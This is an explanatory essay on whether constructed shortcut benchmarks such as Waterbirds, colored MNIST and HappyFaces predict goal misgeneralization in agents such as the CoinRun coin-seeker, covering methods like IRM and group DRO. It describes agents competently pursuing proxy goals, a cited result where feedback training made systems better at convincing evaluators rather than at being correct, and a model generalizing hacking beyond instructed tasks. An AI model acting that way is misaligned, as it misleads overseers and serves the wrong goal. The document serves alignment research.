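# Do synthetic shortcut benchmarks predict real goal misgeneralization?

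## Shortcuts, proxy goals and the question of prediction

The examples used to train a machine learning model often allow more than one way of getting the right answer. A *shortcut*, also called a spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in the situations that matter later. The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the model to base its answer on. Researchers have built many datasets that deliberately include a shortcut, and use them to compare training methods meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts. Some researchers hope that the same methods will keep AI agents, which are systems that act step by step toward some end, from learning the wrong goal. It is an open question how far good scores on these datasets support that hope.

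In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset called Waterbirds. In the training photographs, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95 percent of the landbirds against land. The network correctly labeled 97.3 percent of new photographs with backgrounds in the same proportions, but only 60.0 percent of those with the combination of bird and background it handled worst, because it had learned to rely on the background.

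The agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained it to play CoinRun, a simple video game with a coin to collect, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that bring reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Researchers at DeepMind repeated the experiment. The videos on their companion page, *Goal Misgeneralization*, show an agent that still dodges monsters and obstacles with some skill but has earned no reward when time runs out.

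### How a good average hides a shortcut

Both failures became visible only after something changed. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives later. Tests usually don't include such a shift, because researchers shuffle a single collection of examples and hold some back for testing. The test examples therefore share every regularity of the training examples, including shortcuts.

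*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the category. It could have solved the training task using shape, location or a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect shape to be the rule, but nothing in the pictures marks it as the proper one, which is why Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as lying in the eye of the beholder.

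The star-and-moon pictures are a small *constructed benchmark*, a test in which researchers deliberately put the shortcut into the data or environment. A *natural shift* arises without anyone designing it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could make fairly good guesses based on how common pneumonia was there.

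Ordinary training does little to discourage this. Its technical name is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), and it means choosing the model with the smallest average error over the training examples. With *n* examples, each an input *x* with its correct label *y*, ERM looks for the settings θ that minimize

(1/*n*) × the sum of loss(θ; *x*, *y*) over all *n* examples,

where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a rare kind of example counts for little. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, a little over one percent.

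Researchers therefore also score models by group. A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A classifier that used only the background would average 95 percent accuracy on data with the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The real network's worst-group accuracy was between those two figures. It got at least 99.9 percent of every group right in training, so it had fitted the rare photographs it saw without learning to handle new ones. To measure worst-group accuracy, somebody must first suspect the shortcut and record its value for each test example.

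### Two rules, one training set

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes what the bird classifier and the game agent have in common. Training selects one function from a very large family according to its score on the training data. Two functions can both score well there but behave differently on other data, as with "look at the bird" and "look at the background", or "get the coin" and "go right". In such cases, the score doesn't determine which function training will produce. That depends on the system's *inductive biases*, meaning the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to favor some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

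Shah and colleagues count shortcuts in image classification as goal misgeneralization, the same kind of failure as an agent pursuing the wrong goal. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. In their interpretation, the classifier's goal had become detecting rulers. If they are right, a method that fixes shortcuts in classifiers should at least be worth testing as a fix for wrong goals in agents.

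The background rule gets 5 percent of the Waterbirds training photographs wrong, so a training method can try to correct the shortcut by giving those exceptions more weight. CoinRun's training levels have no such exceptions, because the coin was always at the end of the level. When the shortcut and the intended feature always agree in training, as they do here, the correlation is called *complete correlation*. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in such an environment unless the inductive biases happen to match what the designers wanted.

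D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, make a related distinction. Some shortcuts improve accuracy on the training distribution. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and their judgment may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so the most accurate predictor for those photographs has to use the ink. In other cases, many different predictors score equally well, and which one the model learns depends on an arbitrary choice in the training run. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, and found that models identical in everything except the random seed could end up relying on different shortcuts. A method that makes a model give up the false gain from the ink cannot help when the shortcut and the intended rule score the same, because there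 is no gain to give up. This is reason enough to expect that a remedy could succeed on one benchmark and fail on another.

Classifiers and agents differ more in what happens after they learn the wrong rule. A classifier just gives a wrong label, while an agent takes many further steps and can use everything it has learned about getting around its environment to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes it possible to separate *capabilities*, roughly a grasp of how the environment works, from *goals*, which correspond roughly to the reward. They think this separation is hard to make for classifiers. Shah and colleagues do name a capability that survives in their image cases, "image feature detection", but it is much more limited than the ability to cross a level full of monsters. The analogy between classifiers and agents is therefore good for explaining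 how a system learns the wrong rule, but much weaker for explaining what the system then does with it.

### What goal misgeneralization excludes

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This other goal is a *proxy goal*, which leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior elsewhere. To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers need a *distinguishing situation*, where pursuing the two goals leads to different results, such as a level with the coin in the middle. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behavior can be viewed as carrying out the task well, not that the agent has an inner representation of a goal or a desire for it.

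A faulty reward can cause similar-looking failures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The feedback in that experiment rewarded the wrong thing, whereas CoinRun's reward was sound because the agent got it only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent exploiting a faulty reward scores high, while one that has misgeneralized scores low. A system can have both problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from it.

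Loss of competence is a separate kind of failure. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and had trained alongside an expert partner that always took the right route. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. They did not count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent no longer did anything coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It finished with a reward well below zero, whereas an agent acting at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1.

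*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce the agent's mistakes in unfamiliar environments. But if the reward model is skewed, the agent will also plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Remedies developed for classifiers that make systems more robust in general could therefore leave the goal unchanged, or even make its consequences worse.

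### What would count as prediction

The question of whether shortcut benchmarks predict goal misgeneralization involves three separate claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The most modest claim is that success on one constructed benchmark predicts success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) treats a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. It applies a standard from the study of measurement called *convergent validity*, which holds that tests of the same property should rank methods alike. Agreement would not prove that the benchmarks measure anything useful outside the laboratory. But if two benchmarks rank the same methods in opposite orders, at most one of them can match the ranking on any given real dataset, such as a set of hospital scans.

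The claim that success on constructed benchmarks predicts success on natural shifts needs its own evidence. In a constructed benchmark, researchers know what the shortcut is and can usually label it. In a natural shift, such as a move to a new hospital, the new setting may differ from the old ones in many ways that nobody has listed. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how general-purpose AI systems behave in real use, but their warning is about AI testing in general and leaves open how well methods for removing shortcuts would do.

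The most ambitious claim is that success on these benchmarks predicts that agents will keep the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues give it some encouragement by suggesting that learning *invariant predictors*, models that rely on relationships that hold across several training environments, might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. This is a conjecture about one family of methods. A Redwood Research write-up, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, makes the same connection, starting from classifiers. In its example, a model trained to hack when instructed, but given that instruction only in cybersecurity challenges, might learn to hack whenever a task looks like such a challenge. The write-up's experiments are on text classifiers, and it lists trained policies (the rules by which agents choose actions) and reinforcement learning among future work.

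Success is also harder to define for an agent. Anyone can compute worst-group accuracy once the groups are labeled, but researchers have to decide what counts as an agent failing at the intended goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues make low reward part of their definition without formally defining "low". Predictions also don't have to come from benchmark scores. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to forecast what maze-running agents will pursue in new mazes from the sequence of goals they trained on. Such forecasts could work well even if shortcut benchmarks were useless for this purpose.

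The word "predict" can mean that a benchmark gives the same ranking of methods as the situation of interest, the same size of gain, or only the same kind of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A raises worst-group accuracy by 25 points on a bird benchmark and method B raises it by 15. On X-rays from a new hospital, A gains 3 points and B gains 2. The benchmark predicted the ranking but greatly overstated the gains. If B had gained more than A on the X-rays, the ranking would have been wrong too, though both methods would still have beaten ordinary training. If neither method had helped, the benchmark might still have correctly predicted that ordinary training would produce a model that relies on some irrelevant mark on the scan.

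Which of these is enough depends on the decision. Someone choosing between methods A and B can tolerate a wrong estimate of the gain as long as the order is right. Someone deciding whether a classifier or an agent is safe to deploy needs to know the size of the gain, because the best of several methods may still fail too often. Matching only the kind of failure is a reason to look for a shortcut or a proxy goal, but it isn't evidence that a particular method has removed it.

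## How constructed shortcut datasets are built

A score on a constructed benchmark is evidence about the kind of shortcut its designers put in, which varies widely between datasets. In the training data for colored MNIST, the shortcut predicts the label more reliably than the intended feature does. In Waterbirds the shortcut is slightly less reliable than the intended feature, and in HappyFaces both always indicate the same label.

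### Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) turned MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, into a shortcut test. They gave each picture a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with probability 0.25, so about a quarter of the final labels contradict the digit's shape. Next they colored each picture red or green according to its final label, but used the other label's color for 20 percent of the pictures in one training set, 10 percent in another and 90 percent in the test set. Each set is an *environment*, a collection of data with its own version of the correlation between color and label.

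With these numbers, a rule that uses only shape is right 75 percent of the time in every environment, because the label noise is the same everywhere. A rule that uses only color is right 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment.

Even with both cues available, the most accurate classifier for the training data gives exactly the same answers as the color rule. In the environment with 10 percent wrong colors, shape and color point to different labels in 30 percent of the pictures. Color is right and shape is wrong in 22.5 percent of all pictures (0.9 × 0.25), and the reverse is true in 7.5 percent (0.1 × 0.75), so following color is the better choice when they disagree. The same is true in the other training environment, where the figures are 20 percent and 15 percent. Ordinary training came close to the color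 rule. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent in the test environment. A network that saw the same digits in grayscale scored 73.0 percent on the test.

The label noise makes color a better rule than shape. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows this with a version that replaces each image with two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its color. Each environment is a pair of error rates, the first for the shape bit and the second for the color bit. The original training environments are (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1). The paper also considers (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where shape is right 90 percent of the time and color only 80 or 75 percent. Color is still a shortcut there, but a learner that maximizes accuracy would no longer rely on it.

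Designers also have to decide how the correlation comes about. In the original dataset, the label determines the color. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds a variant in which color and label share a hidden cause, and another in which the colors are random but the selection of pictures for each environment creates the correlation. In the selection variant, the chance that a given picture has a given label stays the same across environments, while in the original it changes sharply. A red 7 looks the same in all three versions, so someone shown a few samples could not tell which version they came from.

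### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues used real photographs. They took a collection of bird pictures that came with an exact outline of each bird, cut the birds out and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, puffins and mallards counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) lists the size of each training group:

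| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

With these group sizes, the background rule averages 95 percent because it gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures right and all 240 in the other two groups wrong. Even labeling every picture "landbird" would average 76.8 percent, because landbirds are much more common.

Waterbirds has no deliberate label noise, so a model that identified every bird correctly would score 100 percent in training, five points more than one that used only the background. This difference favors learning to use the bird, but only weakly, because it comes from just 240 pictures.

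Unlike in the training set, half of the landbirds in the test set are on land and half on water, and the same goes for the waterbirds. If the test set had the training proportions, a sample of 1,000 pictures would include only about 12 waterbirds on land, and one extra mistake would change the accuracy for that group by more than eight percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy by weighting the groups back to their training proportions, so a model that relies on the background can have a high average even though the background doesn't predict the type of bird in the test set.

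The researchers who built Waterbirds also balanced its validation set, the pictures used to choose settings such as how long to train. They warn that in most applications this set would be a random part of the training data, with equally rare exceptions, which would make it harder to choose settings that help the worst group. The balanced validation set is therefore part of what makes Waterbirds manageable.

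Sagawa and colleagues used two other datasets that already contained a shortcut correlation. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender; only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" and "nobody" are correlated with contradiction because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Researchers can define groups in such data, but they cannot paste together more examples of the rare groups.

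### HappyFaces

The company Aligned AI released HappyFaces in 2022 as a simplified test for goal misgeneralization. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labeled training set, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every other face has SAD. Because the correlation is complete, as in CoinRun, the training set doesn't show whether the designers wanted a system to classify expressions or read words, and a system that learns to do either one might be wrong.

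Methods therefore have to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. To make this possible, they also receive unlabeled pictures that include all four combinations of face and word. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabeled examples in which the correlated features disagree. At a mix rate of 10 percent, the face and the word would conflict in 100 of 1,000 unlabeled pictures, but nothing marks which ones. Once a method has both classifiers, a person can show which one was wanted by labeling a single conflicting picture.

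Aligned AI set two measures of performance, using test pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90 percent of the pictures right;
- the average accuracy over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent, which is the area under the curve of accuracy against mix rate, scaled so that a perfect result is 1.

A method can reach an average accuracy of 0.75 without separating the two features. If both classifiers rely on the word, the word classifier is always right and the expression classifier is right half of the time. When the dataset came out, Aligned AI's own method reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent and 0.903 on the area measure. At a mix rate of zero, the unlabeled pictures contain no conflicts, so only a method's inductive biases could separate the features.

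One skeptical reader of the announcement thought the task was a form of clustering, or sorting unlabeled data into groups of similar items. A program could sort the unlabeled pictures into four clusters and use the labeled pictures to recognize the two in which face and word agree. There are only two sensible ways to divide the other two clusters between "happy" and "sad", and these give the two classifiers. The reader didn't expect this crude version to win, because the sorting step ignores the labels. But it shows how much contestants know in advance, since they are told that exactly two features matter. A real set of scans could contain many features that agree in the labeled data but might not agree elsewhere, and two classifiers would not cover them.

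Another reader asked what would stop a contestant from cropping the pictures and training one network on the face and another on the word. Only a rule would prevent this, and it would be needed because the method is supposed to discover the features without the contestant identifying them. The reader who had raised clustering pointed out that a customer buying a safety product would want this kind of knowledge built in. Aligned AI replied that it meant the dataset as a toy model of a tool that monitors a deployed system and detects when features that used to occur together no longer do. Cropping wouldn't help there, since nobody would know in advance where to crop. The placement of the two features in separate parts of the picture is still a weakness, because a method could exploit that layout without anyone intending it to.

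A further suggestion was to delete the exceptions from Waterbirds, which would make the correlation complete while keeping more natural pictures. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, ran this kind of test with altered versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They also give a definition that shows what the deletion changes. For a data distribution *p*, a family of functions *F* and a small number ε, the *ε-optimal set* is

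{ *f* in *F* : expected loss of *f* on *p* ≤ ε },

that is, all the functions that do almost perfectly on that kind of data. Let the loss be the error rate and ε be 0.01. In ordinary Waterbirds the background rule has a loss of 0.05 and is outside the set, while a perfect bird rule is inside. After the deletion of 240 pictures, a twentieth of the data, both rules have zero loss and both are in the set however small ε is. More pictures of the same kind would not remove either of them.

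*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier work often focused on incomplete correlations, where labeled exceptions are available. Most published scores on shortcut benchmarks therefore concern a different problem from the one in CoinRun.

### What the designer chooses

Many other datasets are built in similar ways. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists datasets that designers paste together, collect from the web or, as with Spawrious, produce with an image generator. UrbanCars is a useful addition to the three above because it has two shortcuts.

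Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car onto a street or country scene and placing another object, such as a stop sign or a cow, to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object are the shortcuts, and each matches the car in 95 percent of the training pictures, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5 percent, and neither matches in 0.25 percent, which is 20 of the 8,000 training pictures.

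| Dataset | Cues that compete | Accuracy of a shortcut rule in training | Extra information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Color against digit shape | 80% and 90% | Which environment each picture belongs to |
| Waterbirds | Background against bird | 95% | Group of every picture |
| UrbanCars | Background and object against car | 95% for either shortcut | Both shortcut values for every picture |
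| HappyFaces | Word against expression, with either possibly intended | 100% | Unlabeled pictures with a chosen mix rate |

The last column matters as much as the correlation. Methods that compare environments can't be used on Waterbirds, which has a single training set, and methods that need group labels can't be used on HappyFaces. Even when a dataset has the right kind of information, the composition of that information can determine the result. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) kept the training correlation complete and varied the unlabeled data. On a simple two-dimensional task, Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, found both rules when the features agreed and disagreed equally often, but missed the intended rule when they mostly disagreed. The area measure in HappyFaces only covers mix rates up to 30 percent, so it would not reveal this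 failure.

Datasets with several shortcuts also need different scoring. Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is too narrow for UrbanCars, because it concentrates on the pictures where both shortcuts mislead. They instead measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that a network given ordinary training was 97.6 percent accurate on data with the training proportions. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points with an unusual background, by 11.2 with an unusual object and by 69.2 with both. The combined drop is far larger than the sum of the other two, apparently because the network can use either shortcut when the other one fails. A test that varied only the background would have made this network look fairly sound. For the same reason, a method that suppresses one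 shortcut may make a model rely more on the other.

More shortcuts don't always make a dataset harder. *MiMu* (2025) compares models trained with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut, or both. Models relied heavily on the background and less on the watermark. When trained with both, their performance on shifted data fell between the two single-shortcut results, so adding the weak shortcut reduced the effect of the strong one.

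The hardest setting to specify is how easy the shortcut is to learn compared with the intended feature. Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), varies this neatly. Hidayat put black digit silhouettes on photographs, using *N* backgrounds for each digit that no other digit shared. In training, the background identified the digit perfectly for every *N*, but a larger *N* meant more backgrounds to memorize. In the test, the same photographs appeared behind the wrong digits.

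A small network got 37.5 percent of the test pictures right with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3 percent with eight, and over 91 percent with 32 or more. The labels never favored the digit over the background, but the network switched to using the digit because recognizing ten digits had become easier than memorizing hundreds of photographs.

The switch came at different points for different models. With eight backgrounds per digit, a network with nearly three times as many parameters as the small network scored only 13.0 percent, and changing the small network's loss function lowered its score by 33 points. The comparison of network sizes is less reliable than the other results because Hidayat had to exclude some runs in which the larger networks failed to learn even the training correlation. But how easy a dataset's shortcut is to learn clearly depends on the network and its loss function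 as well as the pictures.

Small choices of material also affect the results. Li and colleagues discovered that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that models use it to recognize cartons. This shortcut arose naturally, and only the test is constructed. They stamped a watermark on ordinary test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy. One standard network's accuracy fell by 26.6 points with the text they chose, but by 6.1 with other Chinese characters and 2.7 with Japanese ones. They chose the text because it produced a large drop and looked most like the watermarks in the training pictures. That is a reasonable way to expose the shortcut, but the size of the drop partly reflects the choice of text.

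### Does failing an easy test mean failing a hard one?

Constructed datasets let researchers say why a model failed as well as how often, because they know the shortcut in advance. Researchers can also vary one factor and hold the rest fixed, as Hidayat did with the number of backgrounds. With natural data, they first have to find the shortcut. Li and colleagues discovered the carton watermark in a collection that researchers had been using for years.

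Another argument for starting with constructed datasets is that a method that cannot make a network ignore the color of a digit seems unlikely to deal with a shortcut that nobody has noticed in hospital scans. On this view, failing a constructed benchmark is enough to reject a method, although passing it proves little.

This assumes that the constructed case is easier in every respect that affects the method, and often it isn't. Colored MNIST is small and simple, but its label noise makes the shortcut the best rule available in training. Plenty of natural data doesn't have this difficulty. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which two imaginary students conclude that ordinary training has a good chance of success when the labels are human annotations that depend on the picture in the same way everywhere. It would be a mistake to reject ordinary training for all such tasks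 because it fails badly on colored MNIST. Hidayat's results suggest a similar problem, because the version with the fewest backgrounds is the simplest to build and describe but the hardest for the network to get right.

A method can also depend on the same property that makes a dataset look hard. DivDis trains several classifiers that agree on the labeled data and disagree on the unlabeled data, and Lee and colleagues state that it will not produce different classifiers when only one function fits the training data well. Taken strictly, this would make ordinary Waterbirds, with its 240 helpful exceptions to the shortcut, a worse setting for DivDis than the version without them. Yet DivDis still improved worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds by over 15 percent when the researchers tuned it without background labels, presumably because a rule with a 5 percent error was close enough to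 a perfect fit. The example therefore weakens the filter argument mainly in principle.

The argument does hold for the best possible method. Ordinary Waterbirds cannot be harder for such a method than the version with complete correlation, because anyone with the ordinary version and its group labels can delete the exceptions to produce the completely correlated one. But the particular methods researchers test may use the extra information poorly or need a different kind of information.

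Failure on a constructed benchmark is therefore most informative when researchers know its cause and can check whether the harder case shares it. A method that gives more weight to labeled exceptions must fail on HappyFaces, which has none. CoinRun's training levels have none either, so this failure is good evidence against using the method there. DivDis needs unlabeled examples in which the features disagree. For CoinRun, these would be levels with the coin in a different place, and they wouldn't need labels for what the agent should do. A good score on HappyFaces would be a reason to try DivDis on CoinRun only if designers had such levels.

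## How mitigation methods work and what information they need

Ordinary training uses only inputs and their labels. Methods for removing shortcuts need extra information, such as a record of where each training example came from, the shortcut's value for each example, or unlabeled examples from the new situation. A method can be used only where the information it needs is available. A benchmark's designers can supply information that the developers of a real system may have no way to get, so a good benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean that those developers could use the method.

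### Several training environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that its inventors tested on colored MNIST, needs training data from several environments and a record of which example came from which. The idea behind it is that a shortcut's relation to the label usually changes from one environment to another, while the intended feature's relation stays the same. IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. With R_e as the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is to

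minimize the sum of R_e(*w* applied to Φ) over all training environments, subject to *w* being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them.

This is hard to compute because it puts a search over classifiers inside a search over representations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore replaces the condition with a penalty. In the practical version, IRMv1, *w* is simply the number 1 multiplying the output of Φ, and training minimizes the sum over environments of

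R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(*w* × Φ) with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)².

A nonzero slope means that making all the predictions in that environment a little larger or smaller would reduce the loss, so the predictor is not optimal there. λ sets how heavily a nonzero slope counts against the predictor.

The paper's main example has two inputs, X1 and X2, and a quantity Y to predict:

- X1 is random noise with variance σ²;
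- Y is X1 plus more noise with variance σ²;
- X2 is Y plus noise with variance 1.

X1 is thus a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 alone is 1 in both. The best coefficient for X2 alone is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, so X2's relation to Y is less stable.

If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for a predictor *f* is the average of (*f* − Y) × *f*. For *f* = X1, the slope is zero in both environments because the noise added to X1 is unrelated to X1. For *f* = 0.968 × X2, the best compromise between the environments, the slope is about +0.31 in the first and −0.31 in the second, so the penalty is about 0.195 × λ. Without the penalty, this rule has a total loss of about 1, compared with 15 for X1. The penalty therefore favors X1 only if λ is above about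 72. Favoring X1 is worthwhile if X2 might stop tracking Y, as it would in an environment where somebody fixed X2 at a million.

On colored MNIST, IRMv1 scored 66.9 percent in the test environment, compared with 17.1 percent for ordinary training and 75 percent for a perfect shape rule. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that IRMv1's inventors chose its settings partly by performance on the test environment. With random settings, IRMv1 still tended to have a lower test loss than ordinary training. However, a network picked using only the training environments would have had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

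One theoretical objection to IRM is that its practical version, IRMv1, doesn't enforce the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this in the two-bit version of colored MNIST, with training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where shape is more reliable than color. The original condition allows only the shape rule and a predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 also allows predictors that use color, and one of these has the lowest training loss. When color reverses, in environment (0.1, 0.9), that predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the shape rule. More training environments don't help if color is wrong less than 28 percent of the time in all of them. However, all three predictors output the label that the shape indicates, so each would be right 90 percent of the time, and they differ only in confidence.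 In real networks trained on the corresponding pictures, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

Another objection is that IRM may need many training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes data that mix invariant features with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. It proves that when the mixing is linear, the IRM solution ignores the environmental features only if there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features.

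An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a grass cue averages 1 for pictures of cows in one country and 3 in another, while a sunlight cue averages 3 and 1. Camels have the same averages with the sign reversed, and both cues have the same spread everywhere. Neither cue has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries. A classifier that uses the sum passes IRM's test and fails in a third country where both averages are negative for cows. Colored MNIST meets the requirement because it has a single shortcut and two training environments, but a photograph's background could vary in hundreds of ways.

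For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments far from the training ones. Its penalty is so small that it would count as nearly optimal under IRMv1. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this predictor, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in experiments. Still, IRM offers no guarantee when the new environment is very different from the old ones, which is when people would want to use it.

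### Group labels

Reweighting requires a group label for every training example. It multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so all groups count equally. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land gets about 1.4. Sampling the groups at equal rates has the same effect on average.

The method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds also uses group labels, but it adjusts the weights during training. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) looks for the settings θ that minimize

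the largest, over all groups, of the average loss(θ; *x*, *y*) within the group.

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then updates the network to reduce the loss on that example, with the size of the update proportional to the group's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four weights start at 0.25, η is 0.1 and the network has a loss of 2 on a waterbird on land. That group's weight rises to 0.305 before rescaling and is 0.289 after it, while the other three fall to 0.237 each. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence over training until their loss falls.

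This mechanism stops working if the network fits every training example, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit with a much stronger penalty on large network weights. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 percent, while ordinary training's fell to 37.8 percent because the rare group contributes little to the average loss that ordinary training minimizes.

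Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. The best value of C on Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

The following table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods in the same way.

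| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Reweighting provided most of the benefit on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group, which hurt performance on the others. Fixed weights can't correct for some groups being harder to learn than others.

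### A small balanced set

Labeling the shortcut in every training example may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that a network that relies on the background has often learned to recognize the bird as well. A network trained on their version of Waterbirds, with the usual 95 percent correlation between bird type and background, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent. Its accuracy rose to 93.7 percent when they showed it the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background. For a network trained with complete correlation, accuracy rose from 38.4 to 94.0 percent. Pretraining on ImageNet may have taught these networks a lot about birds, but the researchers saw similar results on other datasets without it.

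Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, changes only the last layer of the network, which adds up the features from the earlier layers with a weight for each. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common.

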